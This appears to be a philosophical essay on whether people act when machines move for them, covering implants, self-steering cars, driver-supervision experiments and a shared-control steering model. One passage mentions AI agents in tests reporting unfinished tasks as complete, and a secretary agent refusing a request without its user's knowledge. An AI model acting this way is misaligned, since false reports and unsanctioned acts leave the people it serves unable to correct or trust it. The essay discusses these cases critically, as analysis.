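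Feedback can also come from something other than the limb a person is moving. Aguilar imagines mirrors and fake images that show a person what looks like her own limb. She uses these images to try to control the limb, and by luck it moves as she intends. Her intention causes the movement, the movement is sensitive to the intention, and only her mind receives the information. Bishop's definition therefore counts the movement as her action, although she is moving blindly. Similar images fooled participants in an experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963. They saw another person's hand moving exactly as their own did and firmly believed it was the hand they were guiding.

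Bishop could require the signal to come from the movement itself, but a signal can come from the right source by a fluke, and philosophers who study knowledge have long struggled to exclude such flukes.

Aguilar also asks which intention sustains the movement. If the intention that starts a movement also sustains it, Bishop must explain how a single intention lasts and keeps track of the body. If other intentions take over, he must explain how they work together. Aguilar thinks a single lasting intention is more plausible, but finds that Bishop's definition leaves the question open. In his 2020 paper, he treats identifying the intentions that actually guide movement as one of two decisive challenges for causal theories. The driver example shows the difficulty, because her intention to get home lasts throughout the swerve but neither produces nor corrects her turn of the wheel.

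### Manipulated decisions and two kinds of device

Despite these troubles with the definition, most philosophers think that the neurophysiologist's patient does not act. Buckareff applies this verdict to a debate about free will. In that debate, the philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a Professor Plum who is wondering whether to murder Ms White. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he will decide to kill her. He still weighs his reasons and endorses his own desire, so he meets the usual conditions for acting freely in a world where every event has a determining cause. Yet he hardly seems responsible. Pereboom then changes the case in stages until Plum is an ordinary person in such a world, and argues that none of the changes could make him responsible.

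Buckareff replies that the manipulated Plum doesn't even decide. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the causal path from that intention to his intention to kill runs through the intentions of the neuroscientists, who guarantee the result they want. This makes the path deviant in the same way as the one from the patient's intention to her arm. An ordinary chain of causes involves no second agent, so the ordinary Plum can still be acting.

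Buckareff adds that it does not matter that the neuroscientists intend something more specific than Plum does. Suppose Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and Mary, a neuroscientist who wants her to give to some famine relief charity or other, intervenes to make sure she does. Their intentions differ, but the causal path still runs through Mary's intention.

Plum's case differs from the patient's because she contributes nothing after forming her intention, whereas he still weighs his reasons, even if someone has manipulated how much weight he gives them. Buckareff says that any feedback goes back to the neuroscientists. But they don't need to monitor Plum's deliberation to press a button before it starts, so his case gives weaker support than Peacocke's to the claim that he does nothing.

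Buckareff's comparison of two devices is more useful for thinking about machines. In the first case, a neurosurgeon implants a fail-safe that carries out the host's intentions only when they agree with the neurosurgeon's. The fail-safe is not an agent, but Buckareff thinks its intervention still makes the causal path deviant, because it carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. The second device is a reliable prosthetic that replaces damaged pathways in Plum's brain. It has no intentions and does only what the lost tissue did, so Plum still makes his own decisions.

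A causal path can therefore run through a second agent even when the machine on the path is not an agent. The car that stopped at the wreck against John's wishes, as its designers had intended, is rather like the fail-safe. Power steering is more like the prosthetic. The system that swerved around the cyclist partly resembles both, since it was taking the driver where she wanted to go but following its makers' judgement about how to get past. Her claim to the action may be stronger because she switched the system on knowingly, since Buckareff thinks another agent's involvement is especially damaging to such a claim when the person is *not* knowingly cooperating.

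### Could the patient be acting after all?

This problem rests on the judgement that the neurophysiologist's patient does not act, which one could deny. Her intention causes the movement, the movement matches the intention, and a different intention would have produced a different movement. Perhaps these conditions are enough for her to count as raising her arm, even if the causal route is unusual. Aguilar mentions this option but sets it aside because strong intuitions count against it.

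Those intuitions are stronger in some versions of the story than in others. If the neurophysiologist steps in once, on a whim, it seems clear that he moved her arm. But if he has done it faultlessly for twenty years and she relies on him to eat, it would be odd to tell her that she has never lifted a spoon in all that time.

If the neuroscientists had pledged always to do whatever helped Plum achieve his goals, regardless of what they themselves wanted, Buckareff would compare them to the reliable prosthetic and say that they shared responsibility with Plum. Bishop's remark about policies counts against this, since a neurophysiologist with a policy of matching can still abandon it. The answer may depend on how free the helper is to do so.

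If we accept that the patient acts in every version, we have to say that someone can perform a basic action even when another person could have swapped the movement for a different one at will. It seems better to keep the judgement that the patient does not act when the neurophysiologist intervenes on a whim, and to admit that the twenty-year case is unclear.

### Is a machine a second agent?

Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean a being that acts intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a much broader sense, in which anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, uses the example of hogweed to show that philosophers must mean something narrower, since hogweed gives people a rash and would therefore count as an agent in the broad sense.

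Christian List and Philip Pettit, in a 2011 book on organisations as agents, give three conditions for this narrower kind of agency:

- The system has states that represent how things are in its environment.
- It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process these states so that it intervenes suitably when the environment fails to match what they specify.

The conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what a state does within a system, not whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, applies them to AlphaGoZero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program represents the position on the board, aims to win, and picks moves that tend to lead from that position to a win. So it is an agent, at least if functionalism about the mind is true, which Köhler assumes without argument.

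By the same reasoning, the car is an agent too. It registers where the cyclist is, has settings that require a clear gap around him, and turns the wheels when the gap is closing. A software agent that answers letters and books meetings meets the conditions even more easily. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses much the same conditions and treats driverless cars as genuine decision-makers. List suggests some weaker systems may be only advanced tools, and his examples of limited systems include robotic floor cleaners.

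A machine can be an agent in this sense without being responsible for anything. Köhler calls agents that lack the capacities for responsibility *minimal agents*, and counts animals and children among them. If a dog grabs the steering wheel and the car crashes, the dog is a second agent on the causal path, though nobody would blame it as they would blame a person.

Köhler stresses that the conditions are easy to satisfy, and they may be too easy. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room, has a setting, and switches on the heating when the two differ. If that is enough to make it an agent, the world is full of second agents, and people hardly ever do anything without one.

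Shepherd gives a reason for requiring more. He accepts the usage of engineers and biologists, who say that a system has control when its processes drive it towards certain goal-states. But a system can have control in this sense without being an agent, even if it is part of one. A person's early visual system, for example, controls its own processing but doesn't act. Shepherd holds that an agent exercises control only when the guiding state belongs to the agent as a whole and not just to a subsystem. It is not obvious what whole the car's lane-keeping targets would belong to, or whether the car is more than a collection of such subsystems.

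Another doubt concerns where a machine's goals come from. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discusses software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Explaining why it errs in that direction requires knowing that its designers wanted people to seek help, not just how the program works. Popa allows that a machine may set its own sub-goals, but people set the goals that these serve.

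Popa accepts that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency that depends on human agents, and denies only that they are moral agents. Borrowed goals don't rule out agency, since employees also act on goals their employers set. But her argument does make the designers likely candidates for the second agent, as in the case of the fail-safe.

Some researchers have looked for a test that does not depend on intuitions about minds. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on causal models of AI systems, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone reversed a car's steering, so that turning the wheel left sent the car right, a system that worked out what had happened and steered the other way would fit this definition well. A system that kept turning the wheel as before and hit the kerb would fit it poorly. The test might therefore classify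 two cars differently even if they had swerved around the cyclist in exactly the same way.

Whether an AI system is an agent may not have a plain yes-or-no answer. Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, holds that systems based on deep learning are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents, but have unusual combinations of the properties that matter for agency. This reasonably describes many current systems, but it is awkward for Bishop, because applying the feedback condition requires deciding whether the system counts as "anyone".

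### Four cases

Putting a machine in the neurophysiologist's place shows how much depends on this. Suppose a patient has an implant that reads her intention to pick up a glass, moves her arm, and corrects the reach with its own sensors. She may be able to see and feel her arm, or she may be numb and blindfolded. In both cases, the implant receives the feedback and the other parts of Bishop's definition hold.

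| Is the implant an agent? | Does the patient receive feedback? | Does the case satisfy the feedback condition? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes. The signal reaches her mind and nobody else's. |
| No | No | Yes. The signal reaches nobody's mind, so it does not go to someone else instead of her. |
| Yes | Yes | Disputed. It does if she only has to receive the signal, but not if she must be the only one who does. |
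| Yes | No | No. The signal reaches another agent and not her. |

Bishop's definition implies that the numb, blindfolded patient picks up the glass if the implant is not an agent, but doesn't if it is. The words "if to anyone's" make her action depend on whether the implant is an agent, even though the sensors, the circuits and the movement of her arm may be the same either way, and she knows equally little about how the reach is going.

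This would be tolerable if we had a good independent test of whether the machine is an agent. List and Pettit's conditions are too weak, because an implant that senses the arm's position, has a target and reduces the difference already seems to satisfy them. Ruben's soldered-in device would satisfy them too, yet it is hard to believe that a patient who could not feel her arm would stop moving it herself once she had the device. Someone who wants to keep the feedback condition therefore needs a more demanding definition of an agent, presumably one that requires central mental processes, which a simple controller lacks. But then engineers could change whether she is the one who picks up the glass by giving the implant better planning software, even if her arm moved exactly as before.

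When the patient and an agent implant both receive feedback, Bishop's wording suggests that she meets the condition, since the signal returns to her mind. Ruben's reading suggests that she doesn't. Aguilar's relay shows that even if the wording settles what the condition requires, it doesn't settle whether she acts. Unfortunately, shared feedback is also the arrangement most like ordinary supervision, in which the driver and the car's sensors both monitor the road.

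It seems better to return to Bishop's original thought about whose choice the movement was. Suppose the implant would not lift a third glass of wine because its makers thought two were enough. Then it resembles the neurophysiologist, or at least the fail-safe, even when it lifts the first. If it would carry out whatever she intended, it resembles the assistant. We can tell which it resembles without first deciding whether the implant is an agent, although she might have asked for a limit that was set for safety.

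### From an arm to a car

Bishop's definition covers only basic actions. We can use it to determine whether the driver intentionally pressed the button, but not whether she swerved, because she does not move the car as directly as she moves her finger.

Machines may sometimes allow people to act more directly than that. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, discusses devices that turn brain activity into computer commands. A paralysed woman with electrodes in her motor cortex reported that she could control a robotic arm "automatically", without giving it mental commands. If she is right, moving the arm may be a basic action of hers, and Bishop's definition would apply to it. A driver who has handed over the steering does not have this direct control over the wheels.

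To extend the definition to her, we first have to say how the causal path continues after her finger moves. According to Ruben, Bishop himself proposes that the rest of the chain must match the agent's plan, as her practical reasoning represents it. This condition, like a similar one from Mele and Moser, deals with later deviance, but meeting it is not enough to make a swerve the driver's own. The extension also cannot simply exclude second agents from the later part of the path, because then the couple who hired a builder could not have built their house. Whether a machine is a mere instrument in such cases is a separate question.

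The sensitivity condition also has to cover events outside the body, and we have to apply it to a particular event. The trip meets the condition, because the car would have gone somewhere else if the driver had entered a different address. The swerve does not, because the car would have moved the same way even if she had privately wanted to pass the cyclist on the other side. In this respect she is worse off than Peacocke's patient, whose arm follows the patient's own intentions about that movement.

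We should require the result to be sensitive only to the choices the machine offers. Yashin points out that some brain–computer interfaces offer only a few separate commands, such as selecting a file or deleting it. Small changes in what the user intends then make no difference to the result, and there is no continuous movement for an intention to sustain. If we concluded that these users do nothing, we would be denying actions to paralysed people who may have no other way to affect the world.

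An account of acting through machines must also specify which parts of the machine the person acts through. In one of Yashin's examples, an error in an interface should have prevented it from recognising the user's command, but a second error inside the computer cancels out the first and the command goes through. Yashin calls this deviant. In another example, the interface works perfectly, but someone has attached a module that sometimes switches one command for another. This time the module fails to make the switch, so the right command goes through. Here Yashin thinks the user acts normally. Both commands succeed because something malfunctions, and the user could not tell the cases apart from the inside. The difference is that the errors in the first example belong to the system through which the user acts, while the module interferes with that system from outside.

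The same goes for cars. When the software misread the strip of tar, the path was deviant because the mistake lay inside the system the driver was relying on. But suppose a prankster's transmitter is meant to jam the steering but fails, and the car avoids the cyclist in the usual way. That failure lies outside the system, so it doesn't make the path deviant. These judgments depend on where we draw the system's boundary, and machines, unlike bodies, often have no obvious one. A map service or a remote operator could count as inside or outside.

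Finally, the extended feedback condition has to specify what the information is about, where it comes from and when it arrives. The driver's feedback is good on all three counts, because she sees the cyclist and the moving car through the windscreen during the swerve, without relying on the steering system for this information. Whether she could act on it depends on her readiness and ability to intervene.

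The research leader with the secretary agent is in a weaker position. If she relies on the agent's own summaries, the agent both does the work and relays the feedback, like the neurophysiologist in Aguilar's objection. When an agent reports an unfinished task as complete, as some have done in tests, its summary is more like the fake images because it misrepresents what happened. The sent-mail folder is a better source because it holds the letters themselves. But if she opens it on Friday, she is too late to correct the refusal that went out on Tuesday.

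## Whether a supervisor who only watches is guiding

As the car moves over for the cyclist, the driver can see everything she would need to see to correct it. If the swerve was her action even though she did not start it, the most likely reason is that she was watching and ready to step in. Frankfurt made the classic case for counting such readiness as action in his 1978 paper "The Problem of Action".

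### The driver who coasts downhill

Frankfurt thought that causal theorists look for the difference between actions and mere happenings at the wrong time. His complaint, as Carter (2023) explains in *The Coast is Not Clear*, is that if a movement is an action only because of its causes, an action and a mere happening may be exactly alike while they are going on. A woman who is waving could then know that she is waving only by knowing how the movement started.

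Frankfurt's own account begins with purposive movement. Roughly, a movement is purposive if some mechanism would adjust it when other forces threatened to throw it off course. The adjustment must also have a different explanation from the disturbance. If a gust pushes a car to the left, then rebounds off a wall and pushes it back, the car's return to its path isn't a correction, because the same gust explains both movements.

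Many purposive movements are not actions. As the light fades, a mechanism in a person's body controls how far her pupils widen, but she doesn't control it herself. A purposive movement is an action only if the agent itself guides it. The agent doesn't have to be sophisticated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frankfurt's example of a spider that directs its own legs as it walks across a table.

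Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively".

Our supervisor is in nearly the same position as the driver coasting downhill, except that software moves her car instead of gravity. She too sits with idle hands, content with where the car is going. If he is guiding his car, it seems at first that she is guiding hers.

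Guidance of this kind is passive, and Di Nucci thinks it has to be. If controlling a movement were itself an action, explaining action in terms of control would be circular.

### When the capacity is enough

In *Agentially Controlled Action*, Hendrickx calls Frankfurt's theory and the later theories based on it "mere capacity views". They all hold that a person controls a movement if she could intervene in it, even if she never does, but the later theories differ in what they add to this claim.

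Zhu, in *Passive action and causalism* (2004), uses the idea of guidance to make sense of passive action, which sounds contradictory, and argues that causal theories may be unable to account for it. Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, points out that people do many things from habit, without thinking, or even without intending to, and that these are still their actions. In her view, to act is to *settle* whether something happens. A brick that breaks a window settles nothing, since somebody threw it, but a dancer settles how her limbs move, even in details she isn't attending to, because she could stop or change the movements at any moment.

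According to Hendrickx, Levy requires both the capacity and the *opportunity* to stop or continue the movement intentionally. This matters for supervisors, who may know how to brake but not have time to do it.

Di Nucci adds a condition about knowledge for an action to count as intentional. Suppose a man returns a call from a number he doesn't recognise and reaches a friend who got a new phone yesterday. He dialled under his own guidance, but he did not intentionally call his friend, because he could not reasonably have expected to reach him. The driver watching the swerve would meet this condition, but the research leader would not, because her software agent declined the student's request without her knowledge.

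Di Nucci also argues for giving up the causal theory altogether. If the theory holds that an event's causal history alone settles whether it is an action, and control is also necessary, then causal history is not enough. He concedes that this is a little quick, since causal theorists may be able to explain our intuitions about control in some other way, and many have tried. He is arguing against the claim that a movement is an intentional action because a mental state with the right content caused it. He doesn't deny that people have intentions, or that intentions may play some causal role.

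He only sketches his own account of guidance. It could build on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, or it could treat the ability to intervene as a set of dispositions, which a person can have without showing them, just as a glass is fragile even when it is safe in a cupboard.

The view tends to favor delegation. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the hard task is working out how much we can sustainably delegate to them.

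The guidance view may attribute too much to a supervisor who only watches. In Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, a character called Black wants Jones to kill Smith and is ready to take over Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Di Nucci remarks in a footnote that, on the guidance view, Black still seems to take part because he could have intervened. A supervisor has better motives but is in the same position, so by this reasoning she takes part in everything the machine does that she could have intervened in.

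A driving instructor with his own brake pedal can stop the car at any moment, but the learner is still driving. The pedal may give him some part in the journey, though it doesn't make the learner's turns his actions.

### Mele's standing intention

Mele defended the causal theory against Frankfurt in 1997. In the passage Di Nucci quotes, he argues that the coasting driver could hardly be satisfied with the car's motion without some desire or intention about it. So we can credit the driver with an intention to coast, and nothing prevents us from saying that this intention causes his coasting. Normally, if he hadn't wanted to coast, he would have done something else. On this view, a standing intention sustains the movement all the way down the hill.

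Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that Al *might* have such an intention. Perhaps Al intends only to get home, and leaves the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. Zhu adds that even if Al coasts because he intends to, this "because" need not be causal.

Di Nucci also borrows Carolina Sartorio's argument about a bystander who lets a child drown. She holds that he fails to jump in because he never formed an intention to jump, and that any intention he formed *not* to jump doesn't cause his failure. The same could be true of a driver who leaves the wheel alone.

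Mele also offers two stories, which Carter recounts, to show that Al can be acting without meeting Frankfurt's conditions. In the first, a mind-reading demon would have paralysed Al if he had tried to intervene. Al never tries, and Mele thinks he coasts intentionally even though he could not have done anything else. In the second, Al is reckless and has decided to keep coasting no matter what. He is not prepared to intervene, but he is surely still coasting on purpose.

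These examples are more persuasive about coasting than about supervision. Al's intention sustains the coasting by keeping his foot off the brake. The supervising driver's intention may likewise keep her hands in her lap, but the software holds the car on its line around the cyclist. Keeping her hands there affects the swerve only if using them would have changed it. If someone had secretly disconnected her wheel and brakes, she would be only a passenger, whatever she intended. So a standing intention of the kind Mele describes helps show that the supervisor is guiding only if she already has the ability to intervene that Frankfurt requires.

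The reckless driver raises a separate question about what being "prepared" involves. Carter distinguishes a *thick* sense, in which a prepared person has a relevant desire or intention, such as the intention to brake if something goes wrong. In the *thin* sense, she only has to be able to brake. In Carter's variation, Al is coasting towards a cliff, determined not to stop, when he sees his family standing across the road and stamps on the brake. He was prepared to brake in the thin sense all along, even though he had resolved not to.

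Carter prefers the thin sense, which protects Frankfurt's account from the reckless driver counterexample. But it merges Frankfurt's two conditions into one, and it implies that a supervisor absorbed in a novel is guiding as long as she could look up and grab the wheel. For supervisors, it seems better to keep both conditions.

### Breathing

Hendrickx's objection concerns movements that the body already controls. When a woman breathes without thinking about it, sensors in her brainstem and near her heart and neck monitor her blood, chiefly for carbon dioxide. A control centre in the brainstem responds by driving her diaphragm and rib muscles. She can take over whenever she likes, for example to calm herself before a speech. She then uses mostly the same muscles, but the commands also come from the motor cortex, which is involved in voluntary movement.

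A person who is out of breath after a sprint can deliberately breathe harder. She is therefore ready and able to correct her passive breathing if it starts to fail, which is all that a mere capacity view requires. But passive breathing is a standard example of something that is not an action, and both Mele and Di Nucci use it that way.

A defender could accept the result and call such movements actions. But people sometimes wake up short of breath and correct their breathing, so they would count as acting all night while they slept. Di Nucci and Levy instead suggest that our control over such movements is too limited, since nobody can avoid breathing or blinking forever. Hendrickx replies that nobody can hold an arm up forever either, and that a determined person could probably suppress passive swallowing, or override the automatic maintenance of posture, for as long as she liked.

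Another defence is to require that the person be aware of her power to intervene. If she has to be thinking about it, the requirement excludes too much, because drivers change gear without thinking about how they would correct a mistake. If she only has to be able to call it to mind, the requirement doesn't exclude breathing, because she can also call to mind her power to intervene in that.

Hendrickx concludes that control requires actual interventions, though these can be very small. In recent work, Wu, Buehler and Sripada describe agents as constantly directing their attention and making rapid decisions during a movement, some within a few hundred milliseconds. On this account, the coasting driver only looks passive, because he is following the car's speed and direction and repeatedly judging that they need no correction. If he became absorbed in thinking about an argument he'd had at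 work, he would no longer be in control, even with his foot beside the brake.

Close attention is part of careful supervision, but it is not quite a way of controlling a car. A nervous passenger in the back seat may follow the road more closely than the driver and decide a dozen times that it is not yet time to brake, without affecting where the car goes. The driver's attention matters because she has a brake. Watching therefore seems to count as guiding only when the supervisor has the power to intervene and keeps paying attention to decide whether to use it.

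### Gravity or breathing?

Gravity does not steer the coasting car towards any target, so if a gust pushes the car towards a ditch, only the driver can correct its course. The self-steering car has sensors, a controller and motors, the same three kinds of part as the breathing system. It would go around the cyclist even if the driver were asleep, so by Frankfurt's definition its movement is purposive without her. In this respect, an ordinary swerve resembles breathing much more than coasting downhill.

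The analogy with breathing is not perfect. The driver switched the system on for her own purposes and can normally override it for as long as she likes, whereas someone who holds her breath will eventually have to breathe. A person also feels it at once when her breathing falls short, so she can safely ignore it the rest of the time. But a steering system that has failed to detect a cyclist may give no sign, so the supervisor has to notice the failure herself.

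Cohen's *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015) gives an example closer to a supervised machine. Jones is concentrating hard on an exam. Without her knowledge, Black has put a chip in her brain that makes her foot jiggle when he presses a button. The chip does nothing if she intends to keep her foot still, so she could prevent the jiggling at any moment. Cohen argues that, on Steward's view, Jones settles that her foot jiggles. That seems wrong, because if anyone settles it, Black does.

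Steward could add a condition that no other agent's intentions are directly involved. Cohen finds this ad hoc, because it would make no difference if a robot that nobody had designed, or a stray electromagnetic field, moved the foot instead of Black. If he is right, we don't have to decide whether the thing that moves Jones's foot is an agent before we can deny that she is acting, which is an advantage over Bishop's feedback condition.

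Jones does not know about the chip and isn't watching her foot, so she is more like a supervisor looking at her phone than one watching the road. Cohen thinks that settling something requires a conscious intention, but he allows that omissions can be actions. A driver who sees the car start to move over and deliberately leaves it alone has such an intention, even if it is only to let the car continue.

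In the ordinary swerve, the car corrects its own course, and an attentive driver decides whether to let it. Her decision gives her a stronger claim to the action than the sleeper or the back-seat passenger has, but it doesn't show that she was steering.

The comparison changes when the system misses something. If the software has not detected the cyclist, the car is in effect coasting in relation to him, and only the driver could correct its course. Whether she is guiding the car in relation to him then depends on whether she is really able to correct it.

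### How much time she has

Guidance requires a real ability to intervene, and for a driver part of that ability is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a hazard comes into view 60 metres ahead. The system does not respond, but the driver can brake at a constant 8 m/s². At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), or 400/16 = 25 metres. To stop in time, she must start braking within the first 35 metres, which the car covers in 1.75 seconds.

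| Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 24 m | 36 m | Stops with 11 m to spare |
| 1.75 s | 35 m | 25 m | Stops just at the hazard |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 10 m | Hits it at about 15.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 60 m | None | Hits it at 20 m/s |

The impact speed in the third row is √(20² − 2 × 8 × 10), or √240. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react may be watching the road and intending to brake if she has to, in a car whose brakes work, but she cannot prevent the collision by braking. Braking would make it less severe by removing 40% of the car's kinetic energy, and one could argue that this is intervening "more or less effectively". But it does not give her guidance over *whether* the car hits the hazard.

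The same driver could be guiding the car on a slower road. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, which leaves her almost 5.4 seconds before she has to brake. So when we say that a supervisor is guiding a car, we have to specify what she could have corrected and in what conditions.

Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervisor also has to find out that the car is not going to act. Suppose the system normally brakes gently, at 4 m/s². It would need 50 metres to stop, so it would start braking half a second after the hazard appeared. A driver who waits to see whether it does has 1.25 seconds left. If the system usually brakes at the last moment, it is too late for her to stop by the time she can tell that it has failed.

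The limit also applies to the swerve around the cyclist, which took two seconds. If the driver needs 1.2 seconds to respond once the car starts to turn, she could affect only the last 0.8 seconds of the swerve, unless she had seen the cyclist wobble and prepared to respond.

### What supervising drivers do

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment with almost the same distances. Seventy-six people each supervised a car for 30 minutes on a Swedish test track as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The researchers had told the participants that the system had limits, that objects in the lane might require them to act, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Anyone who looked away too much got a reminder.

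Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The drivers had already glimpsed it from the top of a rise. Their car did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit the object. None of those 21 braked, about half had begun to steer, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. The crashes happened even though all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Making people hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

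Trust made more of a difference. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, while none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so crashing may have affected their answers. But Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

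Frankfurt's test for guidance is whether the agent would have corrected the movement if its success had been in danger. Usually we can only guess, because nothing goes wrong. Here the researchers made something go wrong, and 55 drivers corrected the car in time while 21 did not. Both groups had mostly sat and watched for the previous half hour. On Frankfurt's test, the drivers who corrected the car seem to have been guiding it with respect to obstacles like this one, and the others probably weren't.

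The drivers who crashed were probably unable to intervene, but a single failure does not prove this, since even good goalkeepers let in goals. Someone who treats guidance as a disposition could say that these drivers were still able to intervene and that trust prevented them from doing so. That may be enough to blame them for not braking. It is weaker support for calling the car's movement theirs, because guidance is supposed to make the movement likely to succeed, and it failed for nearly half of the drivers who trusted the system.

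These drivers also did not obviously lack preparedness in either of Carter's senses. They could move their arms and feet, and many presumably meant to intervene if they had to, but they apparently did not realize that they had to. A supervisor who is prepared to intervene "if necessary" must also be able to tell when it is necessary, which depends partly on what she knows about the machine.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to supply that knowledge. They put 48 drivers in a simulator, where each driver's car failed six times without warning, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw a green line showing its planned path for the next few seconds, some saw both, and some neither. On these displays, a failure appeared as a missing box or a line running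 through a pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues found that the displays helped drivers take over, apparently by improving their awareness of the situation. The boxes improved awareness most, and the planned path improved trust most. The comparison between displays is tentative, because the study split drivers among four kinds of display and between day and night, leaving only about six in each combination. The gain in trust also has a drawback if drivers who trust the automation are the ones who wait too long to take over.

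Even a driver who notices a hazard in time needs the automation to yield control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a simulator at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, and only the driver's steering could prevent a collision. In one mode, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver full control of the steering, and the automation resumed only after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

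Participants felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering or seemed to intend something different. The more the driver's steering force conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The participants were young volunteers from one university, and every automated trial included a failure, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The study therefore provides little evidence about attention after half an hour of faultless driving. Feeling in control is also not the same as guiding. But resistance can reduce a driver's actual control too. If the car in the worked example resisted her for half a second before yielding, she would have 1.25 seconds to react instead of 1.75, and the driver who needs 1.2 seconds would stop with a metre to spare.

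## When human and machine steer at the same time

Suppose the driver now keeps her hands on the wheel instead of in her lap, and steers around the cyclist while a motor in the steering column turns the same wheel. The software has calculated a slightly different path, so she feels the wheel pull against her. The car passes the cyclist on a path between hers and the software's.

The human and the machine both apply torque (turning force) to one wheel, and each can sense the other's torque through it. Engineers call this *haptic shared control*. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time, with full authority.

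A driver and software can share a steering wheel only if the software's motor gives way to some extent. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) calls such a motor "back-drivable", meaning the driver can push it away from the angle it is holding. If the motor didn't give way, the driver could feel what the software was doing but could not affect it.

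### A wheel on two springs

A simple model treats each party as a spring that pulls the wheel towards a target angle. The stiffer the spring, the harder it pulls for each degree the wheel is off target. Let the human have stiffness *k*ₕ and target *θ*ₕ, and the machine stiffness *k*ₘ and target *θ*ₘ. The wheel settles at the angle *θ* where the two pulls cancel out:

*k*ₕ(*θ*ₕ − *θ*) = *k*ₘ(*θ* − *θ*ₘ)

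Solving for *θ* gives an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness:

*θ* = (*k*ₕ*θ*ₕ + *k*ₘ*θ*ₘ) / (*k*ₕ + *k*ₘ)

Suppose the driver has stiffness 3 and a target of 10 degrees, while the machine has stiffness 1 and a target of 2 degrees. The wheel settles at (3 × 10 + 1 × 2)/4 = 8 degrees. At that angle, the driver pulls with a force of 3 × 2 = 6 units, and the motor pulls back with 1 × 6 = 6 units. She feels the motor's steady pull even though the wheel is still.

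She can gain authority by tensing her arms. If that raises her stiffness to 7, the wheel moves to 9 degrees. Izadi and colleagues note that her grip, her posture and whether she uses one hand or two also matter.

Under traded control, the wheel would stay at 2 degrees until the driver overrode the machine, and then go to 10. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats this kind of switching as a special case of blending in which one party has all the weight.

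The model leaves out the wheel's inertia and damping, which affect how quickly the wheel settles, and the torque that comes up from the road through the tyres. Izadi and colleagues' fuller equation includes all three. The model also doesn't predict where the car goes, which depends on its speed and grip as well as the angle of the wheel.

Most importantly, it holds the targets and stiffnesses fixed, whereas people respond to what they feel. If the driver notices the wheel stopping short of 10 degrees, she can bring it there by pulling as though she wanted about 12.7. If the software compensated in the same way to keep the wheel at 2, the two would pull harder and harder until one gave way or could pull no harder.

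### What is a share of the steering?

The figure of three quarters measures how much a change in the driver's aim would change the outcome, since moving her target by 4 degrees would move the wheel by 3. The machine's aim, in this sense, is just the angle its controller is set to reach. Saying that the driver did three quarters of the steering may claim more than the figure shows.

We could instead ask *who would correct an error*. Stiffness corrects some errors automatically. If a rut knocks the wheel, both springs pull it back, and the driver supplies three quarters of the pull. But they only pull it back to 8 degrees, which may be the wrong angle if the cyclist wobbles further out. The driver or the software then has to notice and choose a new target. A driver who grips the wheel firmly while reading a message still has three quarters of the influence, but only the software could make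 this correction. A driver who rests two fingers on the wheel and watches the road has very little influence at that moment, but she may be the one who would steer to avoid the cyclist.

A third measure is *whose aim the outcome matches*. The wheel is 2 degrees from the driver's target and 6 from the machine's. In the simple model this measure always agrees with the first, because the two stiffnesses determine where the wheel settles between the targets. But if the road slopes and pulls the wheel towards lower angles with a steady force of 24 units, the wheel settles at (30 + 2 − 24)/4 = 2 degrees. This is the machine's target, although the driver's influence is still three times the machine's.

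| Case | Wheel angle | Whose change of aim would change it? | Who would correct an error? | Whose aim does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
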